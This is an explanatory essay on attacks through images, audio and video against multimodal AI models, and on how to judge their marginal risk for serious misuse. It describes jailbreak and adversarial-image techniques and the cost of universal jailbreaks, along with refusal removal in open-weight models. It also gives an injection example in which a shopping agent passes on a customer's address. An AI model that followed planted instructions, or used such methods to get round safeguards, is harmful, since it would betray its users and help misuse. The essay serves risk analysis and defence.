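# Which attacks through images, audio and video matter for serious misuse of AI

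## Images, audio and video as inputs to AI models, and who might attack through them

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, audio or video as well as text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are multimodal, so a user can photograph a leaking tap and ask which part to buy, or upload a scanned contract and ask for a summary. Many of these models also work as agents, taking actions such as clicking through a website from screenshots, running code or moving a machine. Each kind of input gives someone a way to influence what the model does, and that person may not be the user.

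Researchers have published many attacks through these inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) catalogues 65 works in detail, excluding any without peer review. Of these, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. The catalogued attacks vary widely, and even two that both use an image can have almost nothing else in common. One picture might make a chatbot mistake a cat for a dog, while another might make an office agent email out its owner's files.

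### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens (about four characters each in Gemini, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does all further processing on those vectors. Images must also be turned into vectors before the model can process them.

The developer's service first resizes the picture. Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide for programmers who send pictures to Claude, gives the limits for its newer models as 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 "visual tokens" in all. A 3840×2160 picture therefore shrinks to 2576×1449. The system then covers the picture with a grid of patches, each 28 pixels square. A 1000×1000 picture needs 36 patches across and 36 down, so it uses 1,296 visual tokens. OpenAI uses patches 32 pixels square. At the "high" detail setting,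 its GPT-6 Astra model allows 2,500 patches per picture, so a 2048×2048 picture shrinks to 1600×1600.

These details matter a little for attacks, because a person may look at one version of a picture while the model processes a smaller one. Both companies also state that their models get no metadata from the file, so an attacker has to put anything meant for the model in the pixels.

The next steps are clearest in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Molmo2* (2026) describes one such model, in which a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector of features. A connector then pools each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one vector and projects it into the form that the language model takes. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes nearly the same arrangement. The team first trained only the small network that joins the encoder to the language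 model, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned pictures and similar data, and then trained all the parts together. In the previous Qwen generation, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors are "simply put in the context of the language model", just like the vectors for words.

A sentence on a photographed wall and a sentence that the user typed both end up in one sequence of vectors in the language model, and a model trained to follow instructions may follow either. Pictures also give an attacker finer control than words do, because an attacker can change pixel values in tiny steps and the vectors change with them. Text comes from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can swap one token for another but cannot change a token slightly. Jain and colleagues add that vision encoders often come from earlier training on pictures alone and inherit the weaknesses of older image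 classifiers.

Audio goes through a similar process. Google says Gemini's service merges the channels into one, reduces the quality and turns each second into 32 tokens, which represent sounds such as sirens and birdsong as well as speech. Models mostly receive video as a series of still frames. Gemini takes one frame per second by default, and Qwen3-VL adds the time of each group of frames as text. At one frame per second, a model can miss a half-second hand movement because it falls between two frames.

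### Jailbreaks, adversarial images and indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. Suppose that a model refuses a typed request, the user sends the same words as a picture of text, and the model answers. That is a jailbreak. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, write the jailbreaker's problem as an optimisation:

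$$\max_{x}\; S_{harm}(M(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_{tox}(x) < \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the input, $M(x)$ is the model's output, $S_{harm}$ scores how harmful that output is and $S_{tox}$ scores how openly toxic the input looks. (The original formula averages the harm score over many inputs.) The attacker wants the most harmful output from the most innocent-looking input. The constraint is there because many developers back up the model's own refusals with a safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm.

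An adversarial image is an image whose pixels someone has optimised to change a model's output, often without visible change. A photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, and the model describes a dog. The attacker starts from a picture $X$ and searches for a small change $\delta$ that brings the output of the model $F$ as close as possible to a chosen target:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(F(X+\delta),\, Y_{target}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

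$L$ measures the distance from the target, and the condition on the right means no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. An attacker who has the model's weights (white-box access) can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel value. An attacker without the weights (black-box access) has to probe the model with queries, or build the image using another model and hope it also works on this one.

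In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a shopper asks an agent to compare prices, and one of the shops has put small print in a product picture telling AI agents to pass on the customer's home address. The agent does so, and the shopper may never find out. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a review of threats to multimodal systems, names web pages and emails as typical carriers of such instructions.

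People often confuse these terms. "Adversarial image" names a technique, while "jailbreak" and "indirect prompt injection" describe who is attacking whom. An adversarial image can be used for either attack. Jain and colleagues cite two studies from 2023. In the first, Qi and colleagues used a single optimised picture to get past a model's refusals on a broad range of requests. In the second, Fu and colleagues used an optimised picture to make a model call tools, such as a calendar, that the user had not asked for. Plain pictures of text, with no optimisation, can also carry a jailbreak or an injection. A headline about adversarial images therefore leaves open the main question of whether the user is the attacker or the victim.

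### Who attacks whom

Security researchers describe an attack with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and change, and who is harmed. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and Sun and colleagues use much the same list. For attacks through images, it helps to separate the attacker's access from the channel that carries the attack, and to name the victim. Three cases cover most of the attacks people worry about.

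| | A user who wants forbidden help | A third party who plants an image | A user who shows a workbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The person talking to the model | Someone who never talks to the model | The person holding the camera |
| Goal | An answer that the model would refuse | An action that the agent's owner does not want | Advice on hands-on work that has gone wrong |
| Access | The whole conversation, and the weights if the model is open | One web page, document or street sign | An ordinary account |
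| Channel | Any input, doctored or plain | Whatever the agent happens to read or see | An honest photograph or live video |
| Victim | Outsiders whom the user later harms | The agent's owner, or people near the machine | Outsiders whom the user later harms |

Attacking a model is easiest for a user who wants forbidden help, because they see every reply, can try again, and can switch between pictures and text. Harm follows only if the answer is correct and the user manages to act on it, which takes a lot of further work for most weapons.

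The third party starts with a harder task, because they usually do not know what the owner asked the agent to do and may never see whether the attack worked. But an agent acts at once, so damage can follow immediately, and one planted image can reach many agents. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single adversarial image compromised a large population of multimodal agents. However, the agent's owner, developer and operator all want the attack to fail, whereas in a jailbreak the user helps it succeed. Sun and colleagues argue that defenders should protect the whole system, for instance by limiting what an agent may do, because a model that behaves safely on its own can still follow harmful instructions from a page it retrieves. Training also helps, and the *International AI Safety Report* records that success rates for prompt injection have been falling.

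The workbench case need involve no trick at all. Someone is trying to make a dangerous thing, the work has failed, and they photograph the apparatus or point a phone at it and ask what went wrong. Nobody has altered a pixel or hidden an instruction. If the question sounds like ordinary troubleshooting, there may not even be a refusal to get around. The picture supplies what the user could not have put into words, and the reply may supply some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching. Whether the model helps depends on whether it, or a classifier beside it, recognises what is on the bench. A model that shrugged off every adversarial image ever made would be no safer here. (If the model does refuse and the user starts to disguise the bench, the case turns into an ordinary jailbreak.)

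The research literature gives little attention to the case of a plain photograph with a plain question. Jain and colleagues sort the 65 works in their survey into four families by the attacker's main aim: in 20 the attacker aims to cause wrong outputs, in 21 to break safety rules, in 14 to control what the model does and in 11 to corrupt its training, with one work counted twice. The plain photograph and question fit none of these families. This omission is reasonable in a survey of adversarial attacks, but it means that the number of papers on a threat is a poor guide to the size of the threat.

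### Serious misuse, and what an attack success rate measures

Serious misuse here means using AI for mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or severe physical harm, such as steering a robot or vehicle into people. The definition depends on the outcome, whether the attack uses a crude photograph or sophisticated pixel optimisation. It excludes insults, wrong captions and petty fraud, which do real damage but on a smaller scale. Some cases are close to the boundary. A prompt injection that empties one company's accounts probably falls outside the definition, but one that shuts down a hospital network falls within it.

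Most attack papers report an attack success rate. Researchers usually run the attack on each harmful request in a benchmark, and a judge, often another AI model, decides which outputs count as harmful. The rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. A high rate shows that the attack often beats the safeguards in the test, but it does not measure serious misuse, partly because the benchmark can include requests unrelated to serious misuse. Sun and colleagues describe invisible text in a hotel photograph that makes a model produce hate speech instead of describing the hotel. A judge would rightly count that as a success, although it would not help anyone obtain a weapon.

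An attack's overall success rate on a benchmark may not show whether it works on the most serious requests. In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 requests, 25 concern weapons and the rest cover insults, scams and the like. An attack that succeeds on 450 requests has a success rate of 90%, but it could have failed on all 25 about weapons, while one with a success rate of 5% could have succeeded on all 25.

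Judges also tend to score how an answer looks. The formula from Liu and colleagues accounts for how harmful the output is but not for whether the instructions would work, so a confident recipe full of errors can score as well as a correct one. The formula also leaves out marginal risk, which is what the attack gives the attacker beyond what a typed request or a library would have provided. And the target in a study may be an open-weight model with no safety classifier, so the result carries over badly to a commercial service that has one.

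Low success rates can also mislead, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, fifty attempts give a 92% chance of at least one. A service that notices the failures and closes the account would cut that chance sharply, but benchmark runs don't include this safeguard. In the workbench case, there is often no success rate to report because the attacker did not have to break any safeguards.

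### How the dispute began

In 2023 Google's Bard and OpenAI's ChatGPT both began to accept pictures from the general public, and attacks followed within the year. Jain and colleagues list two studies besides those by Qi and by Fu. In one, from 2023, Dong and colleagues built adversarial images on vision encoders that they could inspect and got Bard to describe the pictures wrongly. In the other, Bagdasaryan and colleagues hid instructions in images and sounds. More studies soon followed, and by 2024 Liu and colleagues were calling multimodal models "a more urgent yet less studied risk" than jailbreaks of text models. Critics pointed out that someone who can already jailbreak a model by typing has little use for a doctored picture, however high its success rate. That is a strong objection to much of the work on jailbreaks, but it is far weaker where the attacker cannot type to the model or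 where the picture holds something that typing could not convey.

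## How to measure the risk that one more attack route adds

Marginal risk is the harm that an attack route adds beyond what attackers could already do by other routes. Attackers will generally take the cheapest route that gives them what they want. A new route therefore adds harm only through people who can afford it and could not afford any of the routes that existed before. As a formula:

$$\Delta R = h \times \#\{\, i : c_{new} \le b_i < c_{old} \,\}$$

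Here $\Delta R$ is the marginal risk, $i$ stands for each would-be misuser, and $b_i$ is the most time or money that person can spend. The new route takes $c_{new}$, and $c_{old}$ is the least that any existing route takes. These three amounts can be in hours or money, as long as they all use the same unit. The # sign counts the people who meet the condition in the brackets, and $h$ is the average harm to expect from one person who gets the help. If $c_{new}$ is at least $c_{old}$, nobody meets the condition and the marginal risk is zero.

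### A thousand would-be misusers

In an invented example, 1,000 people want a model's help with a weapon. Of these, 500 can spend at most 1 hour trying to get it, 300 can spend 10 hours, 150 can spend 100 and 50 can spend 1,000. As long as a text jailbreak takes 1 hour, all of them succeed with text, so an image jailbreak does not increase the number who succeed.

Suppose that the developer then hardens the model until a text jailbreak takes 100 hours. Only 200 people can still spend that long on it. An image jailbreak that takes 10 hours raises the number who succeed to 500, so it adds 300 people. If someone then releases an open-weight model that gives equally good help after 10 hours of work, those 300 people can use it instead, and the image jailbreak again adds nobody.

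| Text jailbreak | Open-weight model | Image jailbreak | Succeed without the image route | Succeed with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | none | 10 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 hours | none | 10 hours | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| 100 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 100 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

Even if the 10-hour image jailbreak had the same attack success rate in every case, its marginal risk would rise from 0 to 300 people and then fall back to 0. It matters most after the developer has defended well against other attack routes. Hardening the model against text attacks stopped 800 people, and 300 of them could get through again with the image jailbreak.

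Real budgets don't fall into four groups, so real answers would change more gradually than in the example, where all 300 people would be shut out at once if the image route took 11 hours instead of 10. Real budgets are also hard to find out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate the baseline. Analysts first put a number on each step of a misuse scenario with no language model in it, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement. They then estimate how much risk the use of language models adds. The answer can be no better than those judgements, but the method requires analysts to write their baseline down.

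### Realistic rules for attackers

The cost argument is older than multimodal chatbots. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) applied it to research on image classifiers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules: the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. A common justification was that someone might subtly alter a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash.

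Making such a sign takes effort and expertise, and it may not fool the system in a real car. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A driver who wants to beat traffic cameras doesn't need an adversarial number plate either, because shops sell clear sprays intended to overexpose any photograph of the plate.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignore the usual limit to small changes, which attackers have no reason to respect. They chose the best defence then available for a model that reads handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence within its small-change limit, but it failed every time when they altered only the background of each picture, leaving the digit easy for a person to read. Drawing a single line across the picture at a random angle also worked well, causing an error after a median of six tries.

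They then looked for a real product that would make sense to attack and where the attacker would need an undetectable change, but found no compelling example. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. A user attempting a jailbreak can upload any picture, since nobody else looks at it and the only obstacles are the model's own refusals and perhaps a safety classifier. A third party who plants an image may need it to look unsuspicious, but it doesn't have to resemble any particular original. Few serious attackers therefore have to keep their pixel changes within the limit $\epsilon$.

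The paper also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures and hopes that the model will get one wrong. Many defences against small pixel changes made models worse on ordinary pictures, and so made this attack easier. A safety classifier fails in much the same way when it doesn't recognise a weapons workbench in a plain photograph.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this in the paper. His co-authors held that a classifier with more errors among its possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow thought that the volume of errors was mostly irrelevant to security. He cared more about how easily attackers can find the errors, how reliably the errors recur and how many models share them. Dong and colleagues' attack on Bard supports his point about shared errors, since they had built their pictures using other encoders.

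Shared errors also weaken the comparison with the stop sign. Someone has to knock over each sign separately, but once one person has optimised a picture, thousands can copy the file. For those who copy it, $c_{new}$ is little more than the time needed to find the file.

### Whether real attackers take the cheap route

Gilmer and colleagues reasoned about what attackers would prefer, while Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do. For their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. (An attacker with white-box access uses gradients to optimise an image.)

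A cybersecurity company then gave them data from its working detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing samples. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used tricks that security staff have known for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tactics are often enough, but it doesn't rule out that some attackers use optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so a page that fooled it completely would not have been in the sample. In their conference slides, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

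Their findings on the money and effort that attacks take are more useful for estimating marginal risk. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. This suggests that saving queries can take a lot of human time. Apruzzese and colleagues also counted 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. Readers can therefore learn from these papers whether an attack works, but not the value of $c_{new}$.

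Attackers can optimise without gradients, so the absence of gradient-based attacks in the wild is weaker evidence than it seems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This would normally take more tries than a search with gradients, which show which changes matter most.

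*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the original claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new evidence of what attackers do. It does add a reason, that outsiders can't see such a system's gradients or query it freely. That reason doesn't apply to much of multimodal AI, because anyone can query a public chatbot, or download an open-weight model and compute its gradients.

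### Choosing the baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the same reasoning to the dispute over open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as how much these models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They argued that most researchers had not measured this. For example, researchers might show that an open model gives accurate facts about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same facts are already on the internet.

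Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to first establish who the attacker is, how the attack would work, how much of this harm already happens, and what defences exist. Analysts should then look for evidence of added harm, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. Kapoor's team checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it can't show an increase in risk by itself.

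Two of their own assessments reached very different conclusions. In one, they judged the marginal risk low when attackers use open models to find software flaws automatically, because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the team knew of no malicious user who had succeeded. That judgement concerns the much weaker models of early 2024 and assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, so it is a poor guide to cyberattacks today.

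For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk. People had long been able to make such images in Photoshop, but it took skill. Once someone shares a model tuned for the purpose, people without that skill can make them too. In the formula's terms, $c_{new}$ is below the budgets of some people for whom $c_{old}$ was too high.

The idea has since spread through the industry. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), developers' safety frameworks are especially valuable for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the principle but reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It also argues that a comparison at release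 can't establish how much harm will follow, because people can later fine-tune an open model in ways that weaken its protections.

The baseline for an attack through images is what the attacker could do without the image, so it depends on who is attacking. A user who wants forbidden help could use a typed jailbreak, an open-weight model or a library. A third party who plants an image could instead hide text in a web page or use an older method such as phishing. Someone with a photograph of a failed experiment could describe it in words or ask a person who knows the work, but either might work much less well than showing the model the photograph. An analyst who uses the typed jailbreak as the baseline for every case will underestimate the risk added by planted images and photographs of experiments.

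### Where the formula can mislead

The formula treats all successful routes as giving the same help. In the example, the open-weight model cancelled out the image jailbreak only because its help was equally good. Suppose instead that people who get the closed model's help have a 3% chance of causing a disaster, and people who get the open model's help have a 1% chance. Without the image jailbreak, 200 people use the closed model and 300 use the open one, and the expected number of disasters is 6 + 3 = 9. With it, all 500 use the closed model and the expected number is 15. The image jailbreak adds nobody to the list of people who get help, yet it adds six disasters. A better version of the formula compares the best help that each person can afford with and without the new route:

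$$\Delta R = \sum_i \left( H_i^{with} - H_i^{without} \right)$$

$H_i$ is the expected harm from person $i$ when they use the most helpful route within their budget, or zero if no route is within it.

Attackers can also combine routes. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites Jones and colleagues (2024) for the point that two models with slightly different abilities could do more harm together than either could alone. The same applies to text and images. Suppose a project has two parts, each useless without the other. A typed request gets the first part in 1 hour, and only an image gets the second, in 9 hours. An analyst who considers the image route by itself will find that it helps nobody, but 500 people can spend the 10 hours needed to get both parts. Analysts therefore have to list each useful combination as a separate route and add up the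 time its parts take.

A bad baseline is a bigger problem, because it can make every further weakness look harmless. In the example, the image jailbreak and the open-weight model each take 10 hours. If the developer of the closed model fixes only the image jailbreak, 500 people still succeed. The number would also be 500 if the image jailbreak remained but the open-weight model had never been released. With neither, only 200 would succeed. Each developer can therefore truthfully claim that it adds no marginal risk, although 300 people succeed only because the two developers left at least one of these routes open.

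Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI's safeguards had to stay more protective than the other developer's. Williams and colleagues object that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also doubt that a company can reliably judge a rival's safeguards, and warn that small increases in risk could go unnoticed and add up.

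A reader's comment on the blog post *marginal risk is bs* gives a numerical example about developers who might build an AI capable of killing everyone. Under the commenter's invented assumptions, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, even though nobody would accept the total risk.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* proposes that developers state which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline includes only older technology, such as what people had in 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline also includes the most dangerous models already available. Each new model can look safe against a post-AI baseline while the total risk keeps growing. The post-AI figure still helps a developer decide which attack route to close next, because closing a route that has three easier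 alternatives prevents little harm today.

How long an attack route's marginal risk stays at zero depends on which alternative makes the route redundant. If the alternative is a text jailbreak, the developer can patch it next month, and the image route would then start to matter. An open-weight model can't be recalled once people have copies, but the help it gives falls behind what closed models can offer as they improve.

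## The argument that image jailbreaks add little when text jailbreaks work

Critics of research on image jailbreaks make an argument about users who want forbidden help with a weapon or a cyberattack. It has three premises:

1. Text jailbreaks succeed on the requests that matter.
2. An image jailbreak gives no help that a text jailbreak would not.
3. An image jailbreak is not cheaper.

Image jailbreaks therefore add little risk.

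If the premises are true, the conclusion follows from the definition of marginal risk, because a method that gives the same help and is no easier to use doesn't enable anyone new to misuse the model. But each premise may be true of only some models, and a developer can change whether it is true by updating the model. The argument also applies only to users who try to get round a model's safeguards themselves, not to third parties who plant images for an agent to read.

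### Whether text jailbreaks still work on dangerous requests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 leading AI systems by late 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. AISI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across a range of malicious requests to the same model, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each request. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

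MLCommons, an industry consortium, ran a benchmark that included text-only attacks and attacks that pair text with an image. All 39 models it tested were less safe under attack than in ordinary use.

For some requests, though, jailbreaks now take far more work. AISI's experts attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public in the earlier system. The later one took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

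This comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of request, so it doesn't mean that jailbreaks in general became 40 times harder. In a talk that December, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) described a single model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that some malicious requests needed no jailbreak at all.

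The protection is uneven partly because a safety classifier may cover only one category, such as biology. Categories with few legitimate uses are also easier to block. Security staff ask many of the same questions as hackers, so a strict filter on cyber requests would disrupt a lot of ordinary work. More capable models are not necessarily better protected. When AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

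The gap between models was even wider in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. The team split known jailbreaks into parts and used software to recombine them. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find one.

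| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for cyber requests alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

Some of the jailbreaks that worked on the weaker models used components from public forums and code repositories. FAR.AI says a person could find these components in about fifteen minutes.

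The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes tests of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that experts helped to compose. The basic reasoning behind such a bound is simple. Let $p$ be the share of possible jailbreaks in the pool that would work on a model. The chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

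This falls below 5% once $p$ is above about 0.3%. So working jailbreaks, if any exist, are probably rarer than 3 in 1,000, and someone who picks candidates at random should expect to test more than 300 before finding one. FAR.AI's own calculation also corrects for redundant jailbreaks. The bound doesn't apply to a skilled attacker who learns from each failure. For some models, expert guidance raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

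Skilled attackers still get past safeguards. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to a security vendor's blog post, Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI's system card states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks reportedly kept working through long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

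AISI's success is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol, because AISI's experts attacked versions from before the launch and OpenAI reportedly dealt with the specific jailbreaks they found. OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. It also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years. An attacker who finds a jailbreak for such a model may therefore not be able to use it for long.

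In July 2026, text jailbreaks still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for weapons and cyber requests. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they may work only for experts with time to spend. AISI's evidence about text alone is indirect, because these results don't separate typed jailbreaks from those that use images.

### Whether an image can get help that text cannot

When a model answers a forbidden request shown in a picture, the user gets text much like what a text jailbreak would have produced. If a universal jailbreak already gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards, as AISI found, an image jailbreak can add little. A screenshot of a program, for example, gives the model no more information than the pasted code. The argument applies to any help the user could have asked for entirely in words, including plans, explanations and computer code.

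The argument doesn't apply when the model needs an image to answer, such as a photograph of a failed experiment that a beginner can't describe well. AISI's tests suggest that troubleshooting help based on laboratory photographs can be useful.

Even so, the user may not need an image jailbreak. They can type a jailbreak to get around the refusal and attach an unaltered photograph to supply the information. A model's ability to interpret photographs is therefore a reason for concern, but this adds little to the case for worrying about doctored ones. A doctored image would help only if it got past safeguards that stop a typed jailbreak with an unaltered photograph, or if it took less effort.

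### Whether an image jailbreak is cheaper

A fair comparison of text and image jailbreaks needs the same request and the same trick in both. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) came close to this in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. They work at Appen, a company that supplies data for AI, and recruited 26 people experienced in attacking models to write 726 prompts. Half the prompts combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent that used the same strategy, such as role play. Most of the image prompts paired a harmless picture with harmful text. The others put the harmful text inside the picture or paired a harmful picture with harmless text.

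The team sent every prompt to four models in May and June 2025 and got 2,904 responses. Seventeen raters then gave these responses 47,408 ratings from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written each response or whether the prompt had included an image. Ford and colleagues' reported attack success rates match the share of ratings above 1, so they include responses that raters found only mildly harmful. The right-hand half of the table uses the published counts to show the share of ratings that were 4 or 5.

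| Model | Any harm, text only | Any harm, with image | Very or extremely harmful, text only | Very or extremely harmful, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 8% | 15% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Pixtral 12B | 64% | 61% | 39% | 36% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% | 17% | 24% |
| All four | 35% | 31% | 19% | 16% |

Text did better than images on three of the four models, and the same was true for the more serious ratings. Images had a clear advantage on the fourth model, Qwen VL Plus. Ford and colleagues had expected images to do better overall.

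The success rate affects how many attempts an attacker needs. If we treat each rate as the chance of success per attempt, GPT-4o would take about 3 attempts with text and 12 with images, while Qwen VL Plus would take about 3 with text and 2 with images. An image attack usually takes longer to prepare because it needs a picture as well as the wording. On this evidence, images took more effort than text against GPT-4o and possibly less against Qwen VL Plus.

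The same team later put the identical prompts to four newer models, and 12 raters gave 34,848 ratings to another 2,904 responses. On three of them, text and images now worked about equally well:

| Newer model | Success rate, text only | Success rate, with image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 19% |
| Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen Omni | 33% | 35% |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the success rate with images rose from 8% to 27%, while the rate for text fell slightly. Part of the rise may come from the change of raters, or from GPT-5 refusing outright less often, which gave raters more answers to find fault with. The critics' argument would still hold if images and text worked equally well, since it requires only that images are no easier to use. But if a developer then strengthened its defences against text and neglected images, images would become the easier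 route.

These studies are weak evidence about serious misuse. Their prompts covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, with no separate category for biological or cyber requests. People also wrote the prompts by hand, so the results don't cover images that a computer has optimised pixel by pixel.

The pairs aren't perfectly matched either. In one, the user wants a singer's home address, and the text version names her while the image version relies on her photograph. A model could fail to give the address because it didn't recognise her, and this would count as safer behaviour with images. Text attacks may therefore seem more effective partly because models have trouble interpreting pictures. If so, the gap would shrink as their vision improves, even if their safeguards stayed the same.

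### Open-weight models as a substitute

The argument holds even if text jailbreaks fail on some models, because an attacker can try another model. FAR.AI makes this point about closed models, saying that an attacker who fails with Claude Fable 5 can switch to Grok 4.5, where a universal jailbreak costs an estimated $58. If Grok 4.5 can help equally well with the task, an image jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 adds almost nothing.

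Open-weight models make the substitution even easier. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals trained into these models. Users can also switch off any safety classifier that came with the model, and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals and then doesn't need a jailbreak. An image jailbreak therefore adds almost nothing for the user of an open-weight model, even if it works every time. It could still matter if the same image worked on a closed model, or if someone used it against another person's agent.

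Open-weight models are a good substitute only where they are capable enough, and they still trail the best closed models. In mid-2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart found that the open model Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

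Suppose a closed model released in January is the first that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open model of similar ability would arrive between May and August. Until then, a user who wanted that ability would have to get past the safeguards of the January model or an equally capable closed model. An image jailbreak could add risk during those months, then lose most of its importance when the open model came out. By then, however, the developer may have released a better closed model, and the same thing could happen again. Open models can therefore substitute for most of what closed models can do, but not for their newest abilities.

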